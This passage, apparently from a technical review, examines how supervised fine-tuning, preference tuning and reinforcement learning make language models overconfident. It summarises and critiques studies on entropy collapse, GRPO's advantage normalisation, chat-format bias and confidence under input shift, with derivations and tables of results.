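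Chen and colleagues measured confidence by building an answer to each test problem from the most likely token at every step, then recording the probability the model gave to the whole answer. These probabilities rose over the four epochs. By the end, only a small portion of the model's highly confident answers were correct, so the model was overconfident in the ordinary sense.

This measurement is important because a fall in pass@N does not by itself show overconfidence. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to every problem, its first choice is right 80% of the time, and it can't tell which problems are the exceptions. If it gives its first choice the same confidence $c$ on every problem, pass@N is highest at

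$$c = \frac{1}{1 + (0.2/0.8)^{1/(N-1)}}$$

for $N$ of 2 or more. The best confidence is 80% for two samples, 59% for five and 52% for seventeen. Only the first of these is calibrated. A model that is good at finding answers in many samples has to be underconfident, and a calibrated model would lose some coverage too. Chen and colleagues prove bounds for the general case that also fall as $N$ grows.

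They describe minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising accuracy from one sample, which in this example would require 100% confidence. This is true only when the model can fit the training set completely. Over many new problems, expected cross-entropy is lowest at 80% confidence. The overconfidence therefore comes from fitting individual training answers, as in the repeated-image experiments, and not from the loss inherently rewarding certainty.

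### Easy problems and harder tests

Training on easy problems can become harmful before the first epoch ends. Chen and colleagues took problems the model had not yet seen, grouped them by difficulty, and calculated how a training step on each group would change a test loss based on pass@256. At 11% of the way through the first epoch, a step on any group would lower the loss. At 86%, a step on the easiest group would raise it, and a step on the second easiest would no longer lower it. Since the model had not seen these problems before, repetition cannot be the only cause of the harm.

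Chen and colleagues also tested the model on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems. Over the four epochs, accuracy from one sample rose from 0.2% to 1.9%, but pass@256 fell from 30.5% to 15.2% and coverage with about 4,000 samples fell from 80.5% to 35.8%. They present this as evidence that overconfidence also limits performance on unfamiliar inputs.

The high initial scores overstate the model's ability to solve the problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the right one 23% of the time in 256 tries and 98% of the time in 4,000. With 256 samples, the model did only slightly better than random guessing after one epoch and worse after four. Its score fell because it concentrated its guesses on fewer numbers, many of them wrong. The fall does not show that the model lost an ability to solve the problems, and its accuracy from one sample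 did not get worse.

The effect was also much weaker when the model learned to write out its reasoning. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on worked solutions for five epochs, and pass@64 rose from 51.2% after the first epoch to 61.7% after the third, then fell to 60.9%. The model's confidence in its most likely final answer rose only slightly. Because its solutions can vary and lead to different answers, it can keep more entropy over answers than a model that must answer at once. This setting is more relevant to current models, most of which reason before answering difficult questions.

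### Direct coverage optimisation

Chen and colleagues proposed a replacement for cross-entropy called direct coverage optimisation. Where cross-entropy uses $-\ln p$ for a training answer with probability $p$, the new loss uses the probability of producing that answer at least once in $N$ samples:

$$\ell_N = -\ln\left(1 - (1-p)^N\right)$$

With $N = 1$, this is cross-entropy. For larger $N$, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

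$$F = \frac{N(1-p)^{N-1}\,p}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

This factor shrinks as $p$ rises and is close to zero once $p$ is well above $1/N$. With $N = 256$, the cross-entropy gradient for an answer is scaled to 88% of its size when the answer's probability is 0.1%, 21% when it is 1% and only 3% when it is 2%. Training therefore stops raising the probability of an answer soon after the model can find it in 256 samples. The factor is smallest for easy problems, which did the harm late in the first epoch.

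The new loss kept confidence much lower on MATH and improved coverage with many samples. A model trained for a given $N$ did best when the test used a similar number of samples, and models trained for a large $N$ did worse with few samples. On worked solutions, after five epochs with $N = 64$, the new loss raised pass@64 to 64.3%, against 60.9% for cross-entropy, but lowered single-sample accuracy from 9.9% to 7.8%. It also needs much more computation on such data, because $p$ must cover every line of reasoning that leads to the answer. Chen and colleagues estimated $p$ by sampling 64 solutions for each training problem, which took about ten times as much computation as the training step.

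They also applied the method to formal theorem proving, where a proof checker verifies each step. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to choose proof steps and limited its confidence in each one. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, the best setting raised the success rate on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, from 37.4% to 39.5%. Combining five models with different confidence limits gave 43.6%, while the cross-entropy model reached 39.5% with the same total number of attempts. Much of the gain came from the models searching in different ways.

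### Mixed effects on ranking

Fine-tuning can make a model overconfident while its confidence still helps distinguish good outputs from bad ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* tested how well confidence makes this distinction, using twelve confidence measures and six models, from the small BART to Qwen2.5-14B, on translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics. For each of the 216 combinations of model, task and measure, the study removed outputs in order of increasing confidence and tracked the average quality of the rest. The resulting score is 1 if confidence ranks outputs as well as their true quality would, and 0 if the ranking is no better than random.

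After fine-tuning, there were 112 declines, 43 of them statistically significant, and 104 improvements, 47 of them statistically significant. The study concludes that fine-tuning changes the ranking substantially but in no predictable direction.

The even split is partly an artefact of the scoring. Some of the twelve measures, such as entropy, go up when a model is less confident, and the study does not correct for this in its counts. For BART on reading comprehension, fine-tuning raised the score by 0.63 using average token probability and lowered it by 0.64 using average entropy. The ranking improved in both cases, but the study counts the second as a deterioration. With average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task and worsened in 5, four of them in mathematics.

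This suggests that fine-tuning improves the ranking more often than it harms it, at least for token probabilities. Part of the improvement may come from models learning the task, since some were not attempting it properly before fine-tuning. When the study instead compared the first epoch with the last, only two of the recorded declines were significant.

The study also tracked how fine-tuning changed the confidence and quality of individual outputs. A change counted as relatively overconfident when confidence rose and quality fell, and relatively underconfident when confidence fell and quality rose. When confidence was measured by average token probability, relative overconfidence was more common in 13 of the 18 combinations. For Llama 3.1-8B on reading comprehension, 51% of test outputs showed relative overconfidence and 12% showed relative underconfidence. There were exceptions, such as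 the small model Flan-T5 on translation, where 80% of the changes were relatively underconfident.

Token probabilities tend to become overconfident because minimizing cross-entropy raises them directly. Each training example has one target text, and training concentrates probability on it and similar texts. During fine-tuning, average token probability rose for most test outputs, whether or not the outputs improved. On some datasets, confidence was slightly higher for test examples that resembled the training data, even though resemblance doesn't make an answer correct.

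One consistency measure runs a model several times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and compares the outputs by how many words and phrases they share. With this measure, the mismatches were mostly relatively underconfident. The study does not establish why, but a likely reason is that fine-tuning raises the probability of the target text without directly rewarding agreement between the altered runs, so an output can improve while agreement falls. Shared wording is also a crude measure of agreement, since two correct answers may have few words in common.

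### What the model already knows

The effect of fine-tuning on confidence also depends on how much of the training material a model already knows. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sampled a model's answers to each training question several times before fine-tuning, and classified the questions as known or unknown based on whether the answers were correct. They built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, with the share of known questions ranging from none to all, and fine-tuned Llama3-8B on each.

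The more known questions a training set contained, the worse the model's calibration became. Even one known question for every four unknown ones raised ECE. The same pattern appeared on two other test sets, one of harder science questions and one of mathematics problems, and in Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Training all the weights gave the same result as LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

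When the model was trained on known questions, test accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, the AUROC of confidence was 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions and 0.77 for the one trained on known questions. At that point, the latter was on average more than 85% confident in both its right and its wrong answers.

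The logit-scaling argument explains this well. On known questions, the model already ranks the correct answer first, so training can lower the loss just by making the logits larger, whereas on unknown questions it has to change the answer. The same argument explains why Chen and colleagues found that the easiest problems do the most harm, and why Xie, Tang and colleagues found that calibration is best early in fine-tuning, before accuracy levels off.

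Ordinary fine-tuning sets mix known and unknown questions, and they can still produce severe overconfidence. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on five sets of multiple-choice questions with standard cross-entropy and LoRA:

| Training and test questions | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 15.2% | 0.112 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 18.6% | 0.165 |
| Winogrande, small training set (common sense) | 22.0% | 0.205 |
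| Winogrande, medium training set | 15.5% | 0.148 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 9.9% | 0.095 |

In most rows, as with the repeated images, ECE is close to the error rate, which suggests nearly 100% confidence even in wrong answers. However, the starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so some of this overconfidence may have been there before.

Removing the known questions does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA. They also cite work by Gekhman and colleagues showing that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model more likely to hallucinate, so training only on unknown material could have the same effect.

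The paper's method, CogCalib, keeps all the questions but treats the known ones differently. It counts a question as known if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, which it updates as the model learns. For known questions, it adds a term that discourages high confidence, such as label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct option to the others. Unknown questions keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With label smoothing, average ECE across the five sets fell from 0.145 to 0.045, with no loss of accuracy.

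The choice of questions mattered, because accuracy fell when the researchers applied the extra term to every question or to a random selection of the same size. The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar subjects. After ordinary fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 0.234 on psychology questions. CogCalib with label smoothing reduced this to 0.148, still higher than the ordinarily fine-tuned model's ECE on OpenBookQA itself.

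## Overconfidence after preference tuning and reinforcement learning

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a language model to earn reward. In preference tuning, the reward depends on which of two responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes answers to problems, and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. Neither stage trains the model to match a distribution of text, so the argument that cross-entropy promotes calibration doesn't apply.

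OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is a well-known early example. It includes calibration plots from before and after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), and calibration was much worse after. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint both plots in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

### What a right-or-wrong reward favours

Suppose a model gives answer $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that answer is correct with probability $c_i$, given everything the model can tell from the question. With one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, the expected reward is

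$$J = \sum_i \pi_i c_i$$

If answer $i$ is correct with probability $c_i$ and the model samples it with probability $\pi_i$, a reward of one point per correct answer has an expected value of $\sum_i c_i \pi_i$. This is highest when the model always gives the answer most likely to be correct, whereas expected cross-entropy, $-\sum_i c_i \ln \pi_i$, is lowest when $\pi_i = c_i$. For example, if "yes" is correct 70% of the time and "no" is correct the other 30%, a calibrated model that samples "yes" 70% of the time is right $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. A model that always answers "yes" is right 70% of the time, but its confidence is 30 percentage points too high.

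In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to whole responses. They state that, without a term that rewards entropy, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. This claim is too strong, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. But the reward does not encourage the model to keep any probability on a less likely answer.

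Ma and colleagues argue from theory, not experiment, that the resulting certainty carries over to shifted inputs. They reason that logits change continuously with the input, so a model that is nearly certain on a training problem stays nearly certain on slightly altered versions, even if the alteration changes the correct answer.

Preference tuning can concentrate probability even when people disagree. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, minimises

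$$\ell = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before tuning, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. As Xie and colleagues point out in *Know When You're Wrong*, the loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If people prefer one response 70% of the time, the expected loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the bracket equals $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket is then 8.5. A model that started with equal probabilities for the two responses would end up giving the preferred one about 4,800 times the probability of the other.

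Right-or-wrong scoring also rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues criticize benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to a right-or-wrong reward in training.

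A model may guess even when its output entropy is high. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Its answers varied, as they should when a model doesn't know, but it still didn't abstain.

### How rewarded tokens lower entropy

The best policy for a right-or-wrong reward has low entropy, but this doesn't explain how quickly entropy falls in practice. For that, consider a single training step in one context. Let $r_i$ be the expected reward after token $i$. The token's advantage is the amount by which this exceeds the average:

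$$A_i = r_i - \sum_j \pi_j r_j$$

Differentiating the expected reward through the softmax gives $\partial J / \partial z_i = \pi_i A_i$, so a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logits by $\Delta z_i = \eta\, \pi_i A_i$. For a small step, the probabilities change by

$$\Delta \pi_i \approx \pi_i \Big(\Delta z_i - \sum_j \pi_j \Delta z_j\Big)$$

These changes sum to zero, so the change in entropy is approximately $-\sum_i \Delta\pi_i \ln \pi_i$. Substituting the expression for $\Delta \pi_i$ turns this into a covariance:

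$$\Delta H \approx -\text{Cov}_{i \sim \pi}(\ln \pi_i,\, \Delta z_i) = -\eta\, \text{Cov}_{i \sim \pi}(\ln \pi_i,\, \pi_i A_i)$$

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this form, building on earlier work by Liu. The form assumes that each context has its own independent logits, whereas a real network shares its weights across contexts.

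In practice, the model samples a token $k$, and training raises or lowers that token's probability. The logit of the sampled token changes by $\eta A(1 - \pi_k)$, and every other logit changes by $-\eta A \pi_i$. Suppose a model gives one token 90% and another 10%, so its entropy is 0.33 nats. After one large step, with $\eta A = 1$ for a reward and $-1$ for a penalty, the entropy becomes:

| Sampled token | After a reward | After a penalty |
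|---|---|---|
| The likely one (90%) | 0.29 nats | 0.37 nats |
| The unlikely one (10%) | 0.67 nats | 0.09 nats |

Rewarding a likely token lowers entropy, and penalising it raises entropy. Rewarding or penalising an unlikely token has the opposite effect. Models mostly sample likely tokens, so rewarding correct responses tends to lower entropy and penalising wrong ones tends to raise it.

When the more likely token is also the better one, reinforcement learning rewards it and penalizes the less likely token, and both updates lower entropy. Both raise entropy if the less likely token is better. An early fall in entropy can therefore be a sign of good calibration, because entropy falls when the model's preferences already agree with the reward.

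Cui and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as a single action. The measured covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, large early in training and smaller later. The covariance stayed positive, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was higher on easy problems, where the model's most likely responses were more often correct.

Experiments that changed which tokens the model learned from support the derivation. *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained three Qwen3 models and, in correct responses, left out tokens that already had a probability of at least 99%. Entropy rose during this training but fell when the models learned from every token. Each of these tokens changes the logits very little, because $1 - \pi_k$ is at most 0.01, so their combined effect must come from their number.

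Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, also conclude that rewarded tokens cause most of the collapse in entropy. They found that entropy fell further when the training data was less varied, and faster when they made more updates on each batch of responses. Training on mathematics also lowered entropy on prompts from other domains, but by less.

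Penalties on unlikely tokens also contribute to entropy collapse. Cui and colleagues calculated each token's contribution to the covariance by multiplying the deviations of its log probability and advantage from their averages. The top 0.02% of tokens had a mean contribution of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. Likely tokens can hardly reach such values, because log probabilities can't exceed zero and their average is usually only slightly below it. The extreme tokens are therefore probably unlikely ones in wrong responses. Consistent with this, Jin and colleagues saw the steepest collapse with a setting that let training further reduce the probability of penalised, unlikely tokens.

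### A predictable exchange of entropy for reward

Cui and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. When they did nothing to preserve entropy, it fell steeply and approached zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

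They fitted the relation between validation accuracy $R$ and entropy over tokens $H$ with two constants:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The quantity $e^H$ is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, and accuracy rises linearly as this number falls. At zero entropy $e^H$ is 1, so the predicted maximum accuracy is $b - a$. When fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the formula predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

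A close fit between entropy and accuracy doesn't show that accuracy can improve only if entropy falls, because both change steadily during training. Cui and colleagues themselves say the relation may not be universal, because other models and training data have produced different patterns. Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level while accuracy continued to improve.

Cui and colleagues also outperformed ordinary training by limiting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. Their best method penalised changes to at most 0.2% of tokens and kept entropy more than ten times higher than in the ordinary run. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model. A direct bonus for entropy worked less well, so more entropy isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy. Small bonuses had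 little effect, a large one made entropy explode, and one that stabilised entropy didn't outperform the other methods.

### Fewer plausible continuations

$e^H$ also measures how much post-training narrows ordinary text. In *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, Yang and Holtzman (2025) define the branching factor as $e^H$, where $H$ is the average entropy per token of the generated text. They compared base and post-trained Llama models on knowledge questions, news, stories and other tasks. Post-training reduced the branching factor of Llama-3-70B from about 12 to 1.2. If the branching factor stayed constant for ten tokens, the base model would have about 60 billion plausible continuations and the post-trained model about six. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

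Sampling settings matter less after post-training because the model has so few alternatives left to choose from. On science and mathematics questions, changing the temperature and the cut-off for unlikely tokens lowered the base model's accuracy from 78.0% to as low as 63.5%, while the post-trained model's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

These narrow continuations may already be present in the base model. When Yang and Holtzman started a base model's response with words typical of a post-trained model, its branching factor fell faster than after the base model's own openings. They suggest that post-training mainly steers the model towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's predictions are already concentrated.

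The branching factor usually fell as a response grew longer, whereas Cao and colleagues found that entropy rose in base models' long texts. The sampling methods may explain the difference. Yang and Holtzman sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, which excluded many of the rare tokens that could derail a text.

A low branching factor isn't evidence of overconfidence, because much of the variety lost in post-training may be in wording. When Yang and Holtzman made post-trained models replace their top choice partway through a response, accuracy dropped sharply. The alternatives were often worse, so some of the concentration of probability on the top choice was justified.

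### Confidence can rise while calibration error falls

Ma and colleagues measured how confidence and accuracy change together. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each problem and rewards them relative to one another. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Averaged over five mathematics tests, with confidence taken from token probabilities, the results were:

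| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

ECE fell because accuracy rose by more than 11 points. Positive calibration error, which counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, increased. Its reported value is larger than ECE, which is impossible under the paper's formula, so Ma and colleagues probably averaged over the overconfident groups alone. The fall in AUROC is clearer evidence of harm, since it means that confidence was worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

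The mean confidence of 0.98 doesn't fit the reported calibration errors either. The trained model got 42.5% of the 2024 AIME problems right, so with that mean confidence its ECE should be at least 0.55, but the paper reports 0.37. The two results probably use different measures of confidence. They support the claim that confidence rose, but the size of the overconfidence remains uncertain.

Xie and colleagues found little change in a similar comparison. GRPO lowered the average ECE of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.135 and left its AUROC at 0.81. DPO lowered ECE to 0.117 but reduced AUROC from 0.806 to 0.785. In both cases, higher accuracy accounted for much of the improvement in ECE. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data reduced ECE to 0.034. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't measure how much that first round harmed calibration.

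Jin and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added a term to the objective that either rewarded or penalised entropy. Ordinary GRPO raised the average token probability of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. Penalising entropy strengthened both effects, and rewarding it weakened them. Lower entropy therefore went with greater overconfidence when the rest of the training setup was the same. However, they measured probabilities over the tokens of a response, not confidence in the final answer, and this comparison doesn't give a calibration error.

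### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Adding a calibration target to the reward can reduce accuracy, and Ma and colleagues offer an explanation. If confidence comes from the same probabilities that produce the answer, an overconfident model can lower its confidence only by moving probability towards responses it is less confident in. When confidence and correctness are positively related, those responses are also less likely to be correct, so improving calibration works against improving accuracy.

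Decoupled calibration policy optimisation aims to reduce overconfidence by making the model state its confidence after its answer and training the two parts separately. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The confidence tokens receive more reward the closer the stated confidence is to a target, which combines whether that response is correct with the share of correct responses in its group.

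On the five mathematics tests, the method reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. The model trained with ordinary GRPO had an ECE of 0.372 for its stated confidence. A method that adds a calibration term to a single shared reward achieved a similar ECE of 0.139 but only 56.5% accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from their method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

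The theory behind the remedy assumes a proper scoring rule, one that gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. The method instead scores confidence by its absolute distance from the target, which isn't proper when the target depends on whether a particular response was right. If 70% of responses are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its response is right does best by always stating 85% confidence. The remedy calibrates only the stated confidence and doesn't restore entropy to the reasoning.

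### Predicting chance outcomes

Some questions have no fixed answer, such as whether an experiment will succeed. For these, the model can give a probability and receive a reward based on the outcome. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) used the log-likelihood as the reward. A model that predicts $\hat{p}$ receives $\ln \hat{p}$ if the event happens and $\ln(1 - \hat{p})$ if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, so the best prediction for an event that happens 70% of the time is 70%. The best policy states "70%" every time, so it has zero entropy over answers and is perfectly calibrated.

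GRPO doesn't reach this policy, because of how it calculates advantages. For a group of responses to the same question with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, it uses

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose half the responses in a group predict 70%, the true probability, and half predict 90%. All of them face the same outcome.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Expected value |
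|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for predicting 70% | –0.36 | –1.20 | –0.61 |
| Reward for predicting 90% | –0.11 | –2.30 | –0.76 |
| Advantage of 90%, mean subtracted | +0.13 | –0.55 | –0.08 |
| Advantage of 90%, also divided by the standard deviation | +1 | –1 | +0.40 |

Subtracting the mean reward correctly gives the overconfident 90% prediction a negative expected advantage. But dividing by the standard deviation makes its large loss count no more than its small gain. Since the gain occurs 70% of the time, training makes the prediction more common.

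The bias pushes predictions past 90%, to the highest probability available. Near a prediction $\hat{p}$, the log reward changes at a rate of $1/\hat{p}$ if the event happens and $1/(1-\hat{p})$ if it doesn't. When a group's predictions are close together, the standard deviation of its rewards is proportional to the same rate, so dividing by it cancels the rate. The remaining upward push is proportional to $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, whatever the current prediction.

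Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 20 categories of event, each with its own random probability. A minimal model trained with GRPO predicted 99% for every category above 50% and 1% for every category below it. They then trained Qwen3-4B on real gene experiments to predict the probability that suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in a cell.

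| | Simulation: ECE | Simulation: AUROC | Gene experiments: ECE | Gene experiments: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each reward with the mean of the others in the group, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares it with a learned estimate. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four methods, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

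Removing the division fixes this bias, but a right-or-wrong reward still doesn't promote calibration. If the model had to answer "yes" or "no" about the same event, all of these algorithms would push it towards always saying "yes", because that maximizes the expected reward.

### Post-training, the chat format and a model's own answers

Users normally meet a post-trained model in a chat format, which marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of this format from that of the training. They tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

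| | Base, plain prompt | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| ECE | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Brier score | 0.153 | 0.217 | 0.232 |

Post-training caused most of the deterioration, raising ECE by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027. The effect varied widely between models. In the chat format, ECE was 0.109 for the larger Llama model and 0.421 for the smaller Gemma model, although their base versions had similar values of about 0.06. Like other comparisons of released models, this one can't separate the effects of the different stages of post-training.

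The researchers then tested whether the model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed each of the four options in turn in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They measured confidence as the probability of the word "true", as a stated percentage and as a phrase such as "somewhat high". On average, confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by 16 points for the probability, 18 for the percentage and 27 for the phrase. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

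The bias also appeared when models answered mathematics problems and factual questions without a list of options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own message as one it must have had reason to give. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would instead make models more confident in the user's answer.

They therefore recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how they measured confidence, without further training. But much of the gain probably comes from lowering confidence overall. The confidences in the four options should add up to 100%, yet their average total was about 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own and still 135% to 243% when they appeared to be the user's. Confidence generally didn't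 clearly separate right answers from wrong ones in either format.

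## What happens to confidence when the input shifts

A model's weights are fixed after training, so its confidence on a new kind of input depends on how the network extrapolates. Overconfidence can explain failures on unfamiliar inputs only if confidence stays high, or falls too slowly, as accuracy drops. There are theoretical reasons to expect confidence to rise and others to expect it to fall. In most measurements it falls, but often by less than accuracy.

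### Two accounts of extrapolation

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of some networks rises as inputs move away from the training data. Their result covers networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

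Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some point the scaled input stays in a single region, where the logits are

$$z_i(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_i \cdot x + b_i$$

The difference between two logits then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, unless their slopes are equal, and the probability of the leading class approaches 100%. If the constants are equal and a logit difference of 2.2 gives 90% confidence, doubling the input gives 98.8% and tripling it gives 99.9%. This raises confidence in the same way as scaling up the logits through training, except that the input grows while the weights stay fixed.

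Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed the opposite tendency. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards a constant, which was close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. If label $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the training set, the constant prediction $q$ with the lowest cross-entropy loss is

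$$\arg\min_q \Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln q_k\Big) = \pi$$

For ten equally common labels, this means 10% each, with an entropy of 2.30 nats. Drifting towards this guess therefore raises entropy.

Kang and colleagues found this pattern across eight datasets and three loss functions. To measure each shift, they trained a small classifier to distinguish the training inputs from the test inputs. The main network's predictions were closer to the constant guess when the two were easier to tell apart. Networks that predicted both a number and its variance gave larger variances on unfamiliar inputs, so the drift is not just outputs shrinking towards zero.

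This happens because the weights of the later layers respond strongly to only a few directions in feature space. Training inputs produce features along those directions, but the features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone produced roughly the best constant guess.

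The two accounts are compatible because they concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues' proof restricts inputs to a length of at most 1. The simplified network in that proof has no biases before its last layer, so doubling an input doubles its effect on the output. The same network can therefore make more confident predictions as inputs keep growing and less confident ones on inputs of ordinary size that point in an unfamiliar direction.

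### Which account fits a language model

A language model cannot reach the limit that Hein and colleagues describe. Its inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which have no size to increase, and most current models rescale their internal vectors to a standard length before computing the logits. If $h$ is the rescaled vector and $w_i$ holds the output weights for token $i$, then

$$|z_i - z_j| \le \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert$$

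This bound can still be high enough to allow near-certainty. The argument does carry over in a weaker form, since nothing in the softmax lowers confidence just because an input is unfamiliar.

Kang and colleagues' account fits best when a language model chooses among fixed labels and the unfamiliar text only weakly activates the model's features. For next-token prediction, the best constant guess is the distribution of overall token frequencies, which has high entropy. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that base models' entropy rises as the text they generate becomes less like human writing.

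The direct evidence on text is limited, however. Kang and colleagues used only one text dataset, Amazon reviews, with the small model DistilBERT. For the shifted set, they took reviews by other users and kept only those the model misclassified. Models are usually less confident in their mistakes even on familiar inputs, so this selection alone would bring the predictions closer to the constant guess.

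The account fails when an unfamiliar input contains a strong familiar cue. When Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of faces, networks that estimated age moved away from the constant guess and predicted higher ages. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Images altered to mislead a digit classifier also produced stronger features and predictions further from the constant guess.

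The constant guess also depends on the training objective. In one experiment, a correct label scored 1 point, a wrong label scored −4, and abstaining scored 0. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same one scores $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ points on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. Networks trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the shift grew, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.

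By the same reasoning, the best constant policy under a right-or-wrong reward is always to give the answer that is most often correct, which means zero output entropy. A language model that drifted towards this policy on unfamiliar inputs would become more certain. This is only an inference from the theory, since Kang and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

### An early comparison of methods

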